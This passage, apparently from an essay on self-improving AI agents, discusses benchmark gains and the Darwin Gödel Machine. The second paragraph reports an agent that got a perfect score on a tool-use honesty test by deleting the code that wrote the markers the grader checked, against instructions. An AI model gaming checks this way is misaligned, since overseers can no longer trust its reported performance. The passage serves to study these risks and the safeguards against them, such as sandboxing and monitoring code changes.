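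Wang and colleagues checked for this on other tasks. On 207 problems from a related benchmark that their system had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. Because of concerns about contamination, they also tried a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, where their agent scored 27.0% and the previous leader 24.7%. These results suggest that some of the improvement is real.

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the test. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a language model from pretending to have used its tools. The scoring program detected false claims of tool use by looking for special markers in the agent's logs. After two changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. It did this even though the scoring program was hidden from the agents, and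 this kind of cheating was more common when they could see it. The agent only had to delete the evidence that the test relied on, whereas a false proof has to get past a proof checker.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the procedure that keeps the archive and chooses which agents to modify. Other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another such system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task.

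Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the changes to their code, rather than relying on test scores for safety. Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of how well an agent's descendants will do would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, but their theorem assumes, among other things, that the test environment resets after every trial. The original Gödel machine ran only once and couldn't repeat a trial. A tank's controller can't safely repeat one either if a bad rewrite could burst the tank. Its designers can test each rewrite on a simulated tank as often as they like, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation.
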